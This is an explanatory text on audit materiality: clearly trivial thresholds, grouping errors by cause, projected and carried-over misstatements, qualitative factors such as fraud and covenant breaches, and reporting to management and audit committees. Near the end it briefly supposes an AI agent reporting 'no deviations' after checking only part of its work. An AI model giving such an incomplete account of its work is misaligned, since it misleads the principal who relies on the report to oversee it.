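These counts describe the worst case. Most small errors are well below the threshold, and if their sizes were spread evenly between zero and £250,000, it would take about 40 of them, not 20, to reach £5 million. They would also all have to change profit in the same direction. If each of 20 errors were equally likely to raise or lower profit, independently of the rest, the chance of all 20 having the same effect would be about one in 500,000. Even if each error were £250,000, their net total would typically be about £1.1 million (the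 standard deviation, √20 × £250,000).

An auditor can also use this reasoning to choose a threshold. If the auditor expects up to *N* small errors and wants their total to stay below a share *s* of overall materiality, even if they are all in the same direction, the threshold should be no more than *s*/*N* of overall materiality. With 40 errors and a limit of 10%, the threshold is at most 0.25%, or £12,500 for the manufacturer. The lowest percentage in the FRC's sample is four times as high. A 5% threshold would meet the same limit only with two or fewer small errors. Auditors who use 5% are therefore relying on there being few small errors, or on most of them being far below the threshold or cancelling out.

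### Small errors with one cause

Small errors are least likely to cancel out when they have the same cause. Suppose the manufacturer's 30 warehouses all calculate depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on equipment, with a spreadsheet template that contains the wrong rate. The charge at each warehouse is £180,000 too low, which is below the £250,000 threshold, so an auditor who considers the errors separately can leave out all 30. Together they inflate profit by £5.4 million, more than overall materiality.

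Thirty unrelated errors of £180,000, each as likely to raise profit as to lower it, would have a net total with a standard deviation of about £1 million. The errors from the faulty template don't cancel out, and their number depends on how many warehouses use it. The auditor should therefore treat the wrong rate as one error of £5.4 million and compare that amount with the threshold.

Both standards come close to requiring auditors to group errors by cause before applying the threshold, though neither says so outright. Under AS 2810, auditors may not assume that any error or fraud they find is an isolated case. ISA 450 treats a breakdown in the company's controls, or a wrong assumption used widely across the business, as evidence that other errors may exist. It adds that several immaterial errors in one account may mean the auditor has underestimated the risk there. Since trivial errors must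 also be inconsequential in aggregate, it is hard to justify discarding the warehouse errors one at a time.

The auditor doesn't have to find every instance before listing the error. Two warehouses with the wrong rate already account for £360,000, which is enough to put it on the running list. Once the auditor has traced the error to the template, the next step is to find out who else uses that template.

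A similar problem arises when the auditor tests only a sample. In one of ICAEW's examples, the auditor finds £1,290 of errors in a sample of customer balances worth £474,000. If the other £3,636,000 of balances contain errors at the same rate, the auditor should expect another £9,895. ICAEW's example of a smaller company had a clearly trivial threshold of £7,000. The errors in the sample would fall below that threshold, but the estimate for the untested balances would exceed it.

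Deciding which errors share a cause takes some judgement. A useful test is whether a single correction, such as changing the rate in the template, would have prevented them all. "Carelessness" would fail this test, since it could link almost any two mistakes in the accounts. But grouping too broadly does less harm than grouping too narrowly, because the immediate result is only an extra entry on the running list.

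Noticing the pattern is harder, because auditors do not have to accumulate errors below the threshold. If three people each test a few warehouses and discard the small errors they find, nobody may realise that they have all seen the same mistake. A rough tally of small errors by cause would reveal it. Keeping the tally would take a human team some of the time that the threshold is meant to save, but a software agent could do it with almost no extra work.

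## The running list of misstatements

An auditor adds every error that is not clearly trivial to a running list, even if nobody needs to act on it that day. The auditor can then keep working without losing track of the error, and count it towards a total later. An AI agent whose only threshold is for escalation has no such record of the errors that fall below it.

Under the FRC's standard on misstatements, ISA 450, the auditor considers whether each listed error points to others, tells management about it promptly and asks for a correction. If management corrects the error, it no longer counts towards the uncorrected total, but the auditor still has to record it in the audit file. Near the end of the audit, the auditor decides whether the remaining errors are material, singly or together.

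For example, the list for the manufacturer with overall materiality of £5 million has three entries late in the audit, all of which overstate profit.

| Misstatement | Kind | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's bill that the company left out of its costs | Factual | £0.9m |
| A provision for warranty repairs that the auditor considers too low | Judgmental | £1.4m |
| Stock that appears in the records but not in the warehouses, estimated from a sample | Projected | £1.2m |
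| Total | | £3.5m |

The total is £1.5 million short of overall materiality. That margin has to cover every error the audit has missed.

### Factual, judgmental and projected misstatements

A factual misstatement is one about which there is no doubt. The manufacturer received a £0.9 million bill for work done before the year end and did not record it, and anyone who saw the bill would agree that the accounts are wrong.

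A judgmental misstatement arises when the auditor considers management's estimate unreasonable or its accounting policy inappropriate. The manufacturer has set aside £7 million for warranty repairs, and the auditor would accept anything from £8.4 million to £10 million, so the misstatement is £1.4 million. Management may sincerely disagree, and nobody will know who was right until customers make their claims.

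This uncertainty caused an argument during the drafting of the international standard. A 2004 draft classed errors of judgement as "known" misstatements. The IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2006) reports that many respondents objected that only an error of fact can be known. The board gave errors of judgement their own category but kept the auditor's duty to ask management to correct them. Without that duty, management could avoid the request just by disputing the auditor's view.

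Measuring from the nearer end of the range gives management leeway it can exploit. Warranty provisions of £10 million last year and £8.4 million this year, at opposite ends of the range, would both be reasonable, so neither would be a misstatement. But the change adds £1.6 million to this year's profit. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider whether management is using such changes to reach the profit it wants.

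A projected misstatement is the auditor's best estimate of the error in a whole group of items, based on a sample of them.

### Projecting the errors in a sample

The manufacturer records £60 million of stock in 3,000 product lines. The auditor checks a sample of 100 lines, each recorded at £20,000, and finds that two are missing. The £2 million sample contains £40,000 of error, or 2% of its value. At the same rate, the error in the whole £60 million would be £1.2 million.

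An auditor who listed only the errors found could leave out the £40,000 found in stock because that amount is clearly trivial, and reach a total of £2.3 million instead of £3.5 million. The amount found also depends on how many items the auditor tests. A sample of 50 lines would have turned up £20,000 on average, even though the stock records would contain the same errors. The PCAOB's standard on evaluating audit results avoids both problems by requiring the list to include the auditor's best estimate of the total misstatement in the accounts tested.

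Auditors can project the error in several ways. In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling, an auditor tests every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. The projected error is twenty times that, or $60,000. This method scales up by the number of items, while the manufacturer's auditor scaled up by value. The two methods give the same answer if the sampled items are of average size. If the auditor has examined every item in a group, the auditor lists the errors as found, without projecting them.

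The projection applies only to the group the sample came from. An auditor who sampled only the most valuable stock lines could not assume that cheaper lines had the same error rate.

An auditor can reduce a projection by treating an error as unrepresentative. If the auditor did this with one of the two missing lines, the projected rate would fall to 1%, or £600,000. Adding back £20,000 for the excluded line would give £620,000, about half the original estimate. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard on sampling, allows this only in "extremely rare" circumstances. The auditor must do extra work to establish, with a high degree of certainty, that the error does not affect the rest of the population.

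The true error could also be well above £1.2 million. Suppose each stock line is either wholly present or wholly missing, and 4.5% are missing. The error in stock would then be £2.7 million, and the three entries would total £5 million. A random sample of 100 lines would still include two or fewer missing lines about one time in six.

Auditors allow for this by comparing the projection with tolerable misstatement, which is performance materiality, or a lower amount, applied to a particular sample. Under the PCAOB's AS 2315, an auditor can be reassured by a projected error of $10,000 when tolerable misstatement is $50,000, but not by one close to $50,000. If tolerable misstatement for the manufacturer's stock is the full performance materiality of £3.75 million, the projection is about a third of that, compared with a fifth in the AS 2315 example.

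A projection may be too rough for management to record. If the manufacturer writes off only the two missing lines, it corrects £40,000 and leaves £1.16 million on the list. The auditor can ask management to count the rest of the stock, find the cause and correct the actual error. The auditor must then test further, because management's count may have missed something.

### When the list changes the audit plan

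ISA 450 and the American standard both give two reasons for an auditor to reconsider the audit plan. One is a sign of other errors that, added to those on the list, could be material. Such a sign can appear while the list is still short. If both missing stock lines belonged to the same warehouse, a thief or a faulty scanner might have affected other lines there. The FRC's sampling standard suggests that the auditor identify every item with the common feature, such as a location or period, and extend the tests to all of them.

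The unrecorded bill calls for a similar inquiry. If it arrived in the last week of the year, when the employee who normally enters bills was on leave, the auditor should look for other bills from that week.

The other reason is a total that approaches materiality. Neither standard gives a percentage for this, but the manufacturer's £3.5 million is 70% of overall materiality, and a careful auditor would probably act on it.

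The nine-area model used earlier to illustrate performance materiality gives a rough estimate of the danger. With performance materiality at 75% of overall materiality, and assuming independent errors, the total of the remaining errors had a standard deviation of £2.25 million. If the auditor also accepts £3.5 million of listed errors, there is about a 25% chance that profit is overstated by more than £5 million. That chance falls to about 10% if management corrects the warranty provision, and to about 1% if it corrects everything on the list.

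When the risk is too high, the auditor can, under the PCAOB's standard, either do more tests or make sure that management has adjusted the accounts enough. More testing reduces the uncertainty about what the auditor has missed, while correcting known misstatements leaves more room for missed ones before the total becomes material.

### Limits on offsetting errors

Errors can also make profit too low. Suppose the manufacturer's allowance for customers who will not pay is £2 million too high. Subtracting this from the £3.5 million overstatement would leave a net figure of only £1.5 million, and the accounts would look much safer.

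The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, explained when such netting is acceptable in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). Under the bulletin, companies and auditors should consider each error separately before considering the combined effect on each subtotal and total. If the manufacturer overstated its sales and costs by £6 million each, profit would be correct, but readers would have a false idea of how much the company sells.

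ISA 450 says that other errors are unlikely to offset a material one. The auditor may net small errors within the same account, such as one customer's balance that is too high and another's that is too low, but must first consider the risk of further undetected errors.

The SEC's staff also advise particular care when offsetting an error in an estimate against an error that can be measured precisely. The manufacturer certainly owes the £0.9 million bill, but the auditor could be wrong that the allowance is £2 million too high, in which case nothing would offset the bill.

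Netting also lets management choose which errors to correct. If the manufacturer corrected only the allowance, its profit would rise by £2 million and the net overstatement would go from £1.5 million back to £3.5 million. The PCAOB lists this kind of selective correction as a form of management bias. It also warns about managers who respond to the auditor's list by producing new adjustments that offset the errors on it. The auditor must find out why nobody identified the errors behind these adjustments earlier and consider what this implies about management's integrity.

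### Errors that cannot be added up

Some entries on the list have no amount. Suppose the notes to the manufacturer's accounts misdescribe how it accounts for currency contracts and also inadequately explain how exchange rates affect its profit. These errors can't be meaningfully added up, but ISA 450 still requires the auditor to judge them together as well as separately. The auditor can consider whether they concern the same matter, and whether a reader who saw both would misunderstand the company's currency risk. Errors that recur throughout the notes may also matter more together than any one of them would alone.

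Other errors have an amount, but it does not belong in the profit total. A £6 million item under the wrong balance-sheet heading would exceed the manufacturer's overall materiality. The auditor may still judge the error immaterial if both headings are far larger and it does not affect profit or any important ratio. Adding the £6 million to the £3.5 million would overstate the effect of the errors on profit.

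An AI agent's list would probably contain many entries that cannot be added up. When the charity's agent merged two supplier records, for example, the mistake had no obvious monetary value.

### Asking for every correction

FRC guidance in ISA 450 gives two reasons for asking management to correct everything on the list, even errors far too small to change the audit opinion. Corrections keep the company's books accurate and reduce the risk that small errors from several years will add up to a material one.

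American companies also have a legal reason to make small corrections. Securities law requires listed companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", and the SEC's staff say this test does not depend on materiality. A company need not spend heavily to fix a small error, but leaving one that would cost little to fix is unlikely to be reasonable. By that standard, the manufacturer would have no good excuse for leaving out the £0.9 million bill, which takes a single entry to record. Recounting 3,000 stock lines would take more work, although £1.2 million may well justify it.

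If management refuses to correct a misstatement, the auditor must find out why and consider the reasons, since they may reveal bias. The auditor also asks management to sign a statement that it believes the uncorrected misstatements are immaterial, with a summary of them attached. Managers who dispute an item can add that they do not consider it a misstatement. Even with the signed statement, the auditor must still reach an independent conclusion.

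Before reaching that conclusion, the auditor checks overall materiality against the company's actual results. If a fall in the manufacturer's profit had cut materiality to £3.5 million, the three listed errors would use up all of it and leave no margin for undetected ones.

### Errors carried over from earlier years

An uncorrected error can stay in a company's accounts for years. Suppose that each year the manufacturer also fails to record £1.2 million of holiday pay it owes its staff. After five years, its balance sheet understates what it owes them by £6 million.

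Auditors have two common ways to measure this error. The "rollover" method counts only the £1.2 million that arose in the current year's profit. The "iron curtain" method counts the whole £6 million error in the year-end balance sheet, regardless of when it arose. The table also shows how much of a full correction would be costs that belong to earlier years.

| Year | Rollover | Iron curtain | Earlier years' costs in a full correction |
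|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.2m | £1.2m | None |
| 2 | £1.2m | £2.4m | £1.2m |
| 3 | £1.2m | £3.6m | £2.4m |
| 4 | £1.2m | £4.8m | £3.6m |
| 5 | £1.2m | £6.0m | £4.8m |
| 6 | £1.2m | £7.2m | £6.0m |

With overall materiality of £5 million, the error becomes material in the fifth year under the iron curtain method but never does under rollover. An AI agent that started a new list with each job would miss errors that build up over time, as would an auditor who used only rollover. If the agent overpaid one supplier slightly every week, each error would look small however large the total became.

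The iron curtain method has a different weakness. If the manufacturer corrected the full £6 million in year five, its balance sheet would be right and the method would show no error, but £4.8 million of costs from earlier years would reduce that year's profit.

The SEC's *Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001), an enforcement order that the audit firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, describes its audits of Waste Management, an American refuse company. In the 1993 audit, Andersen's team listed $128 million of errors from that year and earlier ones, equal to 12% of net income before special items. Using what they called the "roll-forward" method, senior partners concluded that the current year's share was immaterial because most of the errors came from earlier years, and Andersen issued a clean opinion. The company agreed to write off the accumulated errors, typically over five to seven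 years.

The list for the following year's audit came to $163 million. In 1998 Waste Management admitted that it had overstated its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion through 1996. The carry-over method helped the partners justify a clean opinion while a large error remained in the accounts, but it does not explain the whole overstatement, since the audit team also knew of problems that it had not turned into proposed corrections.

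The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) responded to the general problem. SEC staff knew of companies that had let an error grow until removing it would distort a year's profit, and had then argued that it should stay on the balance sheet forever. The bulletin tells companies to measure errors by both methods and to adjust the accounts if either result is material, considering all the circumstances. It gives the staff's views and is not a formal Commission rule.

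Measuring both ways matters because the rollover figure is sometimes larger than the iron curtain figure. In one of the bulletin's examples, a company recorded $110 of this year's sales last year, and $50 of next year's sales this year. Customer balances at year end are $50 too high, which is the iron curtain figure. This year's sales are missing $110 and include $50 of next year's, so they are $60 too low, which is the rollover figure. Correcting only the balances or only this year's sales would increase the error in the other to $110.

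When a full correction would materially distort the current year, the bulletin requires the company to correct the earlier years' figures instead, even if the error was immaterial in each of them. The company can do this when it next publishes those figures, without amending its old reports. In year five, the manufacturer's £4.8 million of costs from earlier years is just below overall materiality, so on size alone the company could put the whole correction through that year's profit. In year six the amount would be £6 million, and the company would have to correct the earlier years' figures.

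The American department store group Macy's (2024) revised its earlier accounts after discovering that an employee had hidden about $151 million of delivery costs over roughly three years. By February 2024 the hidden costs had reached $137 million, with $15 million, $41 million and $81 million coming from successive financial years. If Macy's had charged the full $137 million to the quarter in which it reported the discovery, its operating profit of $64 million would have become a loss of $73 million.

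Macy's concluded that the error was not material to any earlier period, partly because it did not affect net sales, operating cash flow or compliance with loan terms. That conclusion is debatable on size alone, since the correction cut pre-tax profit for the 2023 financial year from $124 million to $43 million.

ISA 450 accepts different ways of evaluating errors from earlier years, including rollover and iron curtain, and notes that using the same one each year gives consistency. The IAASB's staff paper explains that auditors were using both methods and that the board did not believe it could impose one on its own, because the change might have significant consequences. The board expected the issue to become less important as auditors asked management to correct every listed error.

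That expectation depends on management agreeing to the corrections. If the manufacturer refuses every year, its auditor must still consider how the earlier errors affect the current accounts. But an auditor who consistently uses rollover could measure the holiday-pay error at £1.2 million in year five, whereas an American company following the SEC's bulletin would also have to consider the full £6 million.

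## Matters that count whatever their size

Auditors also have to consider what an error concerns and how it came about, which can outweigh its size.

Some American companies and auditors used to follow a simpler rule, that an error of less than 5% was immaterial unless something egregious had happened, such as theft by senior managers. Under that rule, a company that had earned £95.5 million could report £100 million. According to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained that companies were deliberately recording errors within a percentage ceiling and then arguing that the effect was too small to matter.

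The SEC's staff responded in their 1999 bulletin on materiality that 5% is acceptable as a first step in judging an error, but that relying only on a percentage has "no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

### Circumstances that make a small error material

The FRC's standard on misstatements, ISA 450, lists eleven circumstances that can make a small error material. Several involve a limit or target that the company has only just met. The manufacturer with overall materiality of £5 million might leave out a supplier's bill for £300,000, which is 6% of overall materiality and just above the £250,000 clearly trivial threshold. The table shows what leaving out the bill could conceal, ignoring tax and the cost of the bonuses themselves.

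| Circumstance | Without the bill | With the bill | Effect of recording the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loan covenant (a condition of the loan) requires net assets of at least £500m | £500.2m | £499.9m | The bank can demand early repayment of £200m |
| Last year's profit was £99.9m | £100.1m | £99.8m | A small rise in profit becomes a small fall |
| Managers share £2m of bonuses if profit reaches £100m | £100.1m | £99.8m | The managers have not earned the bonuses |

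Regulatory limits work the same way as covenants. A bank with barely enough capital to satisfy its regulator could fall below the minimum because of one small error.

The other party to a transaction can matter even when the company is not close to a limit. If the finance director's brother owned the unpaid supplier, shareholders might ask whether someone had hidden the purchase. Auditors can set a lower materiality level for related parties before they start testing, but they may not have known about the brother until they found the bill.

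Other errors are small now but likely to grow. If the manufacturer uses the wrong accounting policy for a new equipment-rental business, the error might be £200,000 this year and £6 million once the business expands. The SEC's staff add that if managers expect a known error to move the share price significantly, the auditor should consider that expectation.

Under ISA 450, these circumstances may lead the auditor to judge an error material, but not necessarily. For example, if the manufacturer had net assets of £550 million, the missing bill would not affect whether it met the covenant.

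### A small illegal payment

The PCAOB's example of a small illegal payment shows that the recorded amount can be a poor guide to a matter's importance. Suppose a sales manager at the manufacturer pays an official £50,000, a fifth of the clearly trivial threshold, to secure a contract worth £30 million a year, and the company records the payment as a consultancy fee.

Under the PCAOB's standard, such a payment is material if it is reasonably possible, meaning there is more than a remote chance, that it could lead to a material liability or loss of revenue. The auditor therefore compares overall materiality with the possible fine and the £30 million contract, not with the £50,000. Correcting the ledger description would make the books more accurate but would not reduce the fine.

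### Why intent matters

Fraud, unlike error, is intentional. The SEC's staff take the view that intent does not automatically make a misstatement material but can be strong evidence of materiality. Managers who deliberately adjust profit by a small amount presumably believe investors will care about the difference. The PCAOB applies similar reasoning to a company that has built a system to calculate an immaterial misstatement, since the effort suggests that somebody wanted the result.

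Intent also affects how far the auditor can trust the person responsible. Suppose the finance director submits a forged hotel receipt for £4,000. The loss is negligible, but the same director supplied the assumptions behind the warranty provision and also signed statements that the auditor relies on.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can illustrate the effect. The figures here are invented. Before finding the receipt, the auditor puts the chance that the director is dishonest at 2%. A dishonest director has a 30% chance of submitting such a receipt, and an honest one has a 1% chance of doing so by mistake, perhaps by passing on someone else's forgery. The updated probability is:

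(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 38%

The result depends on how much more often dishonest directors submit such claims than honest ones do, and the £4,000 does not enter the calculation. For an inaccurate mileage claim, which 10% of honest directors might submit by mistake, the probability of dishonesty would rise only to about 6%. The auditor therefore needs to find out whether the claim was deliberate before drawing conclusions about the director.

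The revised international standard on fraud, ISA 240, applies a similar rule to senior managers. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), an otherwise insignificant fraud by senior management is ordinarily material whatever the amount. The auditor must reconsider the reliability of management's statements and of evidence already obtained. In one of the standard's examples, the partner in charge doubts management's integrity and stops all work on the audit until the company has resolved the matter.

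Seniority matters partly because managers can override the controls that would catch anyone else. But a junior employee's dishonesty can raise similar doubts about a narrower area. If a warehouse worker steals £500 of tools, the auditor may have no reason to doubt the company's sales figures, but may need to check the stock counts again if the same worker does the counting.

### Consequences, hidden errors and the right to know

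A matter can be important to auditors even when the amount is small. It may have large consequences, it may point to errors that nobody has found, or the recipient may have a right to know about it. These three reasons are easy to confuse because one event can involve all of them, but they call for different responses.

The bribe matters mainly because its consequences could be large, so the auditor needs to know how big the fine could be and whether the company might lose the contract. The forged receipt matters because the director may have misstated other things, so the auditor needs more evidence from other sources. Even if the director repays the £4,000, the auditor still has reason to doubt the director's other statements.

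People can have a right to know about something that raises neither of those concerns. The manufacturer might buy cleaning services at a fair price from a company its chief executive owns. The purchase may do no harm and suggest no wrongdoing, but shareholders are still entitled to learn of it if the accounting rules require disclosure. ISA 450 recognises that, for public bodies, accountability and probity can affect whether an item is material. The law may also require auditors to report certain matters, including illegal acts, whatever the amount.

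An auditor who confuses the reasons can stop too early. If the auditor treated the forged receipt only as something the audit committee had a right to know, they could report it and then go on relying on the director's word. Treating the bribe only as a sign of other bribes could lead them to search for more payments and overlook the fine for this one.

The housing charity's agent faced a similar mix when it sent £300 to a supplier's new bank account. Later payments might go to the same fraudster, and someone might have changed other suppliers' details too.

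### Fraud that is clearly inconsequential

Size matters least when the auditor finds fraud, but the IAASB still decided that auditors needed a way to set minor cases aside. Its 2024 draft of the revised fraud standard covered every fraud or suspected fraud, including unproven allegations. The AICPA (2024), the American accountants' professional body, warned that the draft could require onerous work on inconsequential cases and distract auditors from bigger risks. The standard setter AASB (Canada) (2024) found that people disagreed about whether the draft exempted such cases.

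The IAASB responded by letting auditors exclude a fraud from further consideration if it is "clearly inconsequential". *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the IAASB's fact sheet on the new standard, explains that auditors must first understand what happened. They do this by asking managers about it, normally at least one level above the people involved, and assessing any investigation or remedy the company has undertaken. ISA 240 (Revised) gives an example of a clearly inconsequential fraud, a theft limited to employees taking immaterial assets.

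An auditor can discard a £200 bookkeeping error because it is small, but not a £200 theft. The amount is a poor guide to whether the theft matters until the auditor knows who took the money and how.

The auditor must report even a clearly inconsequential fraud to the appropriate level of management, because managers share the primary responsibility for preventing fraud. If the fraud involves management or employees with significant roles in the company's controls, the auditor must also tell those charged with governance, however small it is. For fraud by anyone else, the draft required the auditor to tell them only if it caused a material misstatement. The IAASB lowered that threshold in the final standard to anything more than clearly inconsequential. If warehouse staff at the manufacturer stole £300,000, the auditor could have told only management under the draft, but would almost certainly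 have to tell the audit committee as well under the final standard.

Small frauds can also add up. The AUASB's *Basis for Conclusions ASA 240* (2025) describes the Australian board's proposal for a final check on whether trivial cases might matter together. The revised standard requires a general review of fraud risks before the audit ends, but not this check.

ISA 240 (Revised) takes effect for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The FRC (2026) has adopted the same date for the British version. For companies with calendar-year accounts, the first audits under the new standard will cover 2027.

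### When a large error is immaterial

An error's nature can also make it less important than its amount suggests. ISA 450 allows for this when an item is under the wrong balance-sheet heading. Suppose the manufacturer's £6 million item is stock recorded as money owed by customers. The correct totals are £180 million for stock and £240 million for customer balances, so the error changes them by 3.3% and 2.5%. Both are current assets, which a company expects to turn into cash within about a year, so total current assets and profit stay the same. The auditor could reasonably judge the error immaterial even though it exceeds overall materiality.

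The same amount could matter much more under different headings. If the manufacturer had current assets of £150 million and recorded £6 million of short-term debt as long-term, its current liabilities might appear as £100 million instead of £106 million. The ratio of current assets to current liabilities would then appear to be 1.50 instead of about 1.42. If a lender required a ratio of at least 1.45, the error would hide the manufacturer's failure to meet that requirement.

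An auditor who judges a £6 million classification error immaterial must still tell management about it and ask for a correction, because the error is large enough to stay on the running list of misstatements.

### Size first, then nature

In practice, the amount sets each matter's starting tier, and the matter's nature or circumstances can then raise or lower that tier. The table applies this to the manufacturer.

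| Matter | Amount | Tier by size alone | Likely tier after considering its nature | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bill that hides a covenant breach | £300,000 | Running list | Material | Large consequences |
| Bribe recorded as a consultancy fee | £50,000 | Clearly trivial | Material | Large consequences and possible hidden errors |
| Finance director's forged receipt | £4,000 | Clearly trivial | Material | Possible hidden errors |
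| Warehouse worker's theft of tools | £500 | Clearly trivial | Report to management | Management's right to know |
| Stock recorded as customer balances | £6 million | Material | Running list | No effect on profit or important ratios |

A matter can rise from the lowest tier to the highest, but a large error cannot fall below the running list. Management therefore still hears about the error if an auditor is too willing to excuse it, which limits the damage.

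### The cost in predictability

Two people can apply a £250,000 threshold and get the same answer, but they are less likely to agree on whether a £300,000 error masks a trend. ISA 450 lists eleven circumstances to consider, the SEC's bulletin lists nine and the PCAOB's standard lists sixteen, but none of them assigns weights to the circumstances.

Evidence that auditors judge materiality inconsistently is old but suggestive. The SEC's bulletin mentions two studies that the American accounting standard setter had considered by 1980. One found that judgements were not uniform, and the other suggested that many auditors used a rule of thumb of 5% to 10% of net income. Using a percentage may make judgements more consistent, but auditors then lose the benefit of considering each error's circumstances.

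The new fraud threshold leaves similar room for disagreement. Respondents to the British consultation asked for examples of clearly inconsequential fraud, according to the FRC's *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* (2026). The FRC declined to add any and left the decision to professional judgement. As with clearly trivial errors, though, any doubt counts against treating the fraud as inconsequential.

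Discretion can also help a company excuse a large error. Macy's, for instance, cited its unaffected sales and cash flow when it concluded that its hidden delivery costs were not material to earlier years. But if a threshold is completely predictable, managers can keep their misstatements just below it, as Levitt described.

Auditors and audit committees can recover some predictability by agreeing in advance which matters to report. ISA 240 (Revised) encourages them to discuss early in the audit which minor frauds the committee wants to hear about. An AI agent's principal could likewise name matters that the agent must report whatever the amount.

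## Who is told: management, audit committee, group auditor and regulator

Auditors report a listed misstatement first to the managers who can correct it, then to the audit committee if they don't. They report weaknesses in a company's controls in a similar order but grade them separately. In the United States, the SEC may also be told of a serious illegal act if the company fails to deal with it.

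### Managers who can correct the error

Under the FRC's ISA 450, the auditor reports an error to the level of management with the responsibility and authority to evaluate it and act on it. At the manufacturer with overall materiality of £5 million, the financial controller can record the missing £0.9 million bill. The £1.4 million disagreement over warranty repairs probably has to go to the finance director, because a controller may have no power to change the company's estimate.

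The standard requires the auditor to report errors "on a timely basis" but sets no deadline in days. Timely reporting gives managers a chance to check the figures, say whether they disagree and make corrections. How soon the auditor must report depends on the error. The stock records, for instance, would take much longer to correct than the missing bill. If the auditor mentioned the stock two days before the directors approved the accounts, management would have little choice but to refuse the correction.

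### What the audit committee receives

Suppose management records the bill but leaves the warranty provision and the stock records unchanged. The auditor must tell the audit committee about the remaining £2.6 million in uncorrected errors and their possible effect on the audit opinion, and ask again for corrections. The auditor must also explain the effect of uncorrected errors from earlier years and list each material error individually.

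When there are many small uncorrected errors, ISA 450 lets the auditor give only their number and overall monetary effect. If management left twelve errors of £300,000 each uncorrected, all inflating profit, the committee might learn only that twelve misstatements overstate profit by £3.6 million. This saves reading time, but the committee couldn't tell whether nine of the twelve came from the same warehouse. If six of the errors instead raised profit and six lowered it, the overall effect would be zero. An auditor can avoid both problems by grouping the errors by cause and totalling overstatements and understatements separately, although the standard does not require this.

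The PCAOB's *AS 1301* (2012), the American standard on communicating with audit committees, requires more detail. The auditor must give the committee the same schedule of uncorrected misstatements that management received. The auditor must also explain to the committee why the errors are immaterial, including factors other than size, or establish that management has adequately done so. Even if the errors are immaterial now, the auditor must warn the committee that they, or whatever caused them, could make future accounts materially wrong. The manufacturer's unrecorded holiday pay, which builds up every year, is an error of this kind.

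AS 1301 also covers errors that management has corrected. The auditor must tell the committee about any that are not clearly trivial and that the company might not have found without the audit, and discuss what they imply about its financial reporting. Recording the £0.9 million bill puts this year's accounts right, but the procedure that missed it may miss another next year. The FRC's guidance is weaker, suggesting that telling the committee about corrected material misstatements may help it review the company's controls. The bill is well below overall materiality, so a British auditor could decide not to tell the committee about it.

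The duty to report corrected errors to the audit committee may be easy to overlook because a corrected error no longer affects the audit opinion. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* lists the schedule of corrected misstatements among the required communications that auditors of smaller public companies most often fail to provide.

American auditors must make all these reports before issuing the audit report, and sooner if a matter is significant or needs prompt correction. To save time, they may tell the committee's chair first and the other members later. They can report orally or in writing but must keep a record either way. They must also report disagreements with management that could be significant to the accounts, even if the two sides have settled them. They need not report differences of opinion that arose from incomplete facts and disappeared when the auditor learned more.

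### The signed statement on uncorrected errors

Under ISA 450, the auditor asks management and, where appropriate, those charged with governance to sign the statement that uncorrected errors are immaterial. The FRC adds that asking them to write down their reasons for not correcting the errors may focus their attention on those errors and how they arose.

A signature also removes some ambiguity. A finance director who hasn't answered an email about the warranty provision may have rejected the correction or never read the message. After signing a statement with the £1.4 million misstatement attached, the director can't plausibly deny knowing about it.

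In American audits that cover internal control, management must also provide written statements about control weaknesses, including whether it has resolved the ones the auditor previously reported. If management refuses, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* directs the auditor to withdraw from the audit or decline to give an opinion.

### Weaknesses in controls

Auditors grade a control weakness by what could go wrong, so it can be serious even if no error has occurred. Suppose one employee at the manufacturer can add new suppliers to the payment system and also approve payments to them. The payments total £40 million a year. The auditor finds no misstatement among them, but the employee could still invent a supplier and approve payments to it.

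Under AS 2201, severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a misstatement, and on how large the misstatement could be. The auditor does not have to put a percentage on the likelihood. An overstatement generally cannot exceed the amount in the books, so false supplier costs could in principle reach the £40 million recorded. An understatement could be larger, because the recorded amount does not limit how much could be missing.

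Another control can make the weakness less severe if it is precise enough to catch a material error. A monthly spending review that investigated unexplained differences above £1 million might catch one, but a review that looked only at differences above £6 million could miss a misstatement of £5.5 million.

The PCAOB's *AS 1305* defines three grades of weakness, while the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 265* (2025) has two, with no separate grade for a material weakness.

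| Grade | Meaning | American route | British route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control is missing, badly designed or not working, so staff may not prevent or detect errors in time | To management in writing if the audit covers internal control; the auditor also tells the audit committee that this report has gone out | To management, orally or in writing, if it merits management's attention |
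| Significant deficiency | Important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | To management and the audit committee in writing | To the audit committee in writing, and normally to management too |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that controls will miss a material misstatement | To management and the audit committee in writing | The same as a significant deficiency |

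If an American audit covers only the financial statements, the auditor may choose whether to report the lowest grade.

Several deficiencies that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness. Fraud by senior management is an indicator of a material weakness whatever the amount, so the finance director's forged £4,000 receipt would be an indicator. Another is a material misstatement that the auditor found and the company's own controls would have missed.

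American auditors must send their written report on significant deficiencies and material weaknesses before they issue the audit report, or earlier if the company needs to act quickly. British auditors of unlisted companies may send theirs after the audit report, but it must be in the final audit file, which they ordinarily complete within 60 days of that report. They can describe a problem orally first so the company can start fixing it, but they must put any significant deficiency in writing.

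Under AS 1305, auditors should not state in writing that they found no significant deficiencies, because the statement may reassure readers more than a limited search justifies. British auditors must explain that their report covers only the weaknesses they identified during an audit designed for another purpose. An AI agent that reported "no deviations" after checking only part of its work could mislead its principal in the same way.

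Even if the company decides that fixing a significant deficiency would cost more than it is worth, ISA 265 requires the auditor to report it, and to repeat the report in each audit until the company fixes it. The auditor need not repeat a lesser deficiency unless, for example, new managers may not know about it. But under the FRC's guidance, a lesser deficiency left unfixed may become a significant one, which the auditor would then have to report to the audit committee.

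### Reports from component auditors

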